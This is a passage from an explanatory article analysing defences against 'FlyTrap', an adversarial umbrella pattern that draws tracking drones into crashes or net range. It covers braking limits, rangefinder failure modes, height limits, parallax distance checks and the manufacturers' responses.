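to stop. Suppose it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At the recorded speed of 5.6 metres per second, it needs 3.7 metres. To stay 9 metres away, it would have to start braking at 12.7 metres, which is further away than the Mini 4 Pro was when the test began. The controller therefore has to limit the approach speed as well. At 12 metres, a drone with a 9-metre minimum may approach at no more than 5 metres per second. At 2 metres, with a minimum of 1 metre, the limit is 2.7 metres per second, and it falls further as the drone gets closer.

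A minimum distance of 1 metre prevents most collisions but not capture with a net. Drones that follow from 2 metres are already within net range, so a minimum distance could protect them from capture only by changing how people use them.

A rangefinder adds weight, and the power a multirotor needs to hover grows roughly as weight^1.5. A 10-gram sensor on the 275-gram Starling would raise hover power by about 5.5 per cent and shorten a 30-minute flight to a little over 28 minutes. On a Crazyflie with the AI deck, the same sensor would use up nearly all of the remaining payload and raise hover power by about half. The sensor's own consumption matters less. At half a watt, it would add 1 per cent to the load of a 50-watt drone.

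Rangefinders can also fail. A narrow beam may miss the person and hit the ground behind them, especially if the sensor points straight ahead while the camera looks down. Bright sunlight can mask a laser pulse, and a dark or slanted surface may return too little light. If the software treats a missing reading as a clear path, an attacker only needs a surface that returns no signal, but if it treats one as a blocked path, the drone stops following whenever the sensor gets no reading.

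A false reading in the other direction is less dangerous but easy to cause, because anybody can trigger the limit by stepping between the drone and the person. The limit should therefore block only movement towards the obstacle. If it also made the drone back away, an attacker could make the drone hit a wall or tree behind it.

Some drones could enforce a minimum distance without a rangefinder by staying above a minimum height. A drone that stays 9 metres higher than a person is never less than 9 metres away, however small the box becomes. The Mini 4 Pro descended to 5.3 metres in the recorded attack. It already measures its height, so this limit would need only a software change. But a drone that measures height from its take-off point gets closer to the ground when it follows somebody uphill, and the owner may not want footage from 9 metres up.

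### Moving sideways for a second view

A drone can also move to get better evidence. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a system that keeps an internal description of the scene, chooses a new camera position and updates the description from the new view, so it doesn't have to rely on a single image. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) develops this idea further. Both treat the patch as part of a three-dimensional scene, where its appearance changes with the camera's position. A pattern that works from one side may therefore fail from another.

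In the FlyTrap simulations, the umbrella pattern worked about equally well at up to 10 degrees from a head-on view, and became much weaker at around 30 degrees. A drone would probably have to circle the person by about 30 degrees to weaken the attack, which means flying 6.3 metres at a distance of 12 metres, or about 1 metre at a distance of 2 metres. At 5 metres per second, the longer path takes more than a second. The person can also turn the umbrella to face the drone, so changing the viewing angle works better against patches on parked cars or walls.

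The drone can also estimate the distance by moving sideways, even if the umbrella turns, because two images taken from different positions work like those of a stereo camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 1 metre, a person 12 metres away shifts by 83 pixels in the image, and one 24 metres away by 42. The drone could compare the distance calculated from this shift with the distance implied by the size of the box, and detect that the person hasn't moved away.

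The person may walk during the measurement. At 5 metres per second, the drone flies 1 metre in 0.2 seconds, and a pedestrian covers about 0.3 metres in that time. The shift in the image is then between 58 and 108 pixels at 12 metres and between 29 and 54 at 24, so the two distances can still be told apart. If the attacker shrinks the box gradually, the difference is smaller and a single measurement may not be enough. The drone also needs precise measurements of its own movement and rotation. This method would need no extra sensor on a drone that already has visual-inertial odometry, but it still needs testing in flight.

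### The makers' response

Xie and colleagues informed both manufacturers before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not meant for military purposes (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). The article mentions no reply from HoverAir and no fix.

DroneXL says a fix may require redesigning the tracking system, because the drone is working as intended when it keeps the box at a constant size. That may be too pessimistic for the crashes, since approach speed and height can be limited in the flight software. Preventing an attacker from drawing the drone into net range is harder, particularly if the drone has no forward distance sensor.

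In a UC Irvine statement (2026), Shaoyuan Xie, who led the study, called for better security before such drones are used more widely in critical infrastructure. He added that operators should reconsider flying them in public or for law enforcement if they are this easy to take over.
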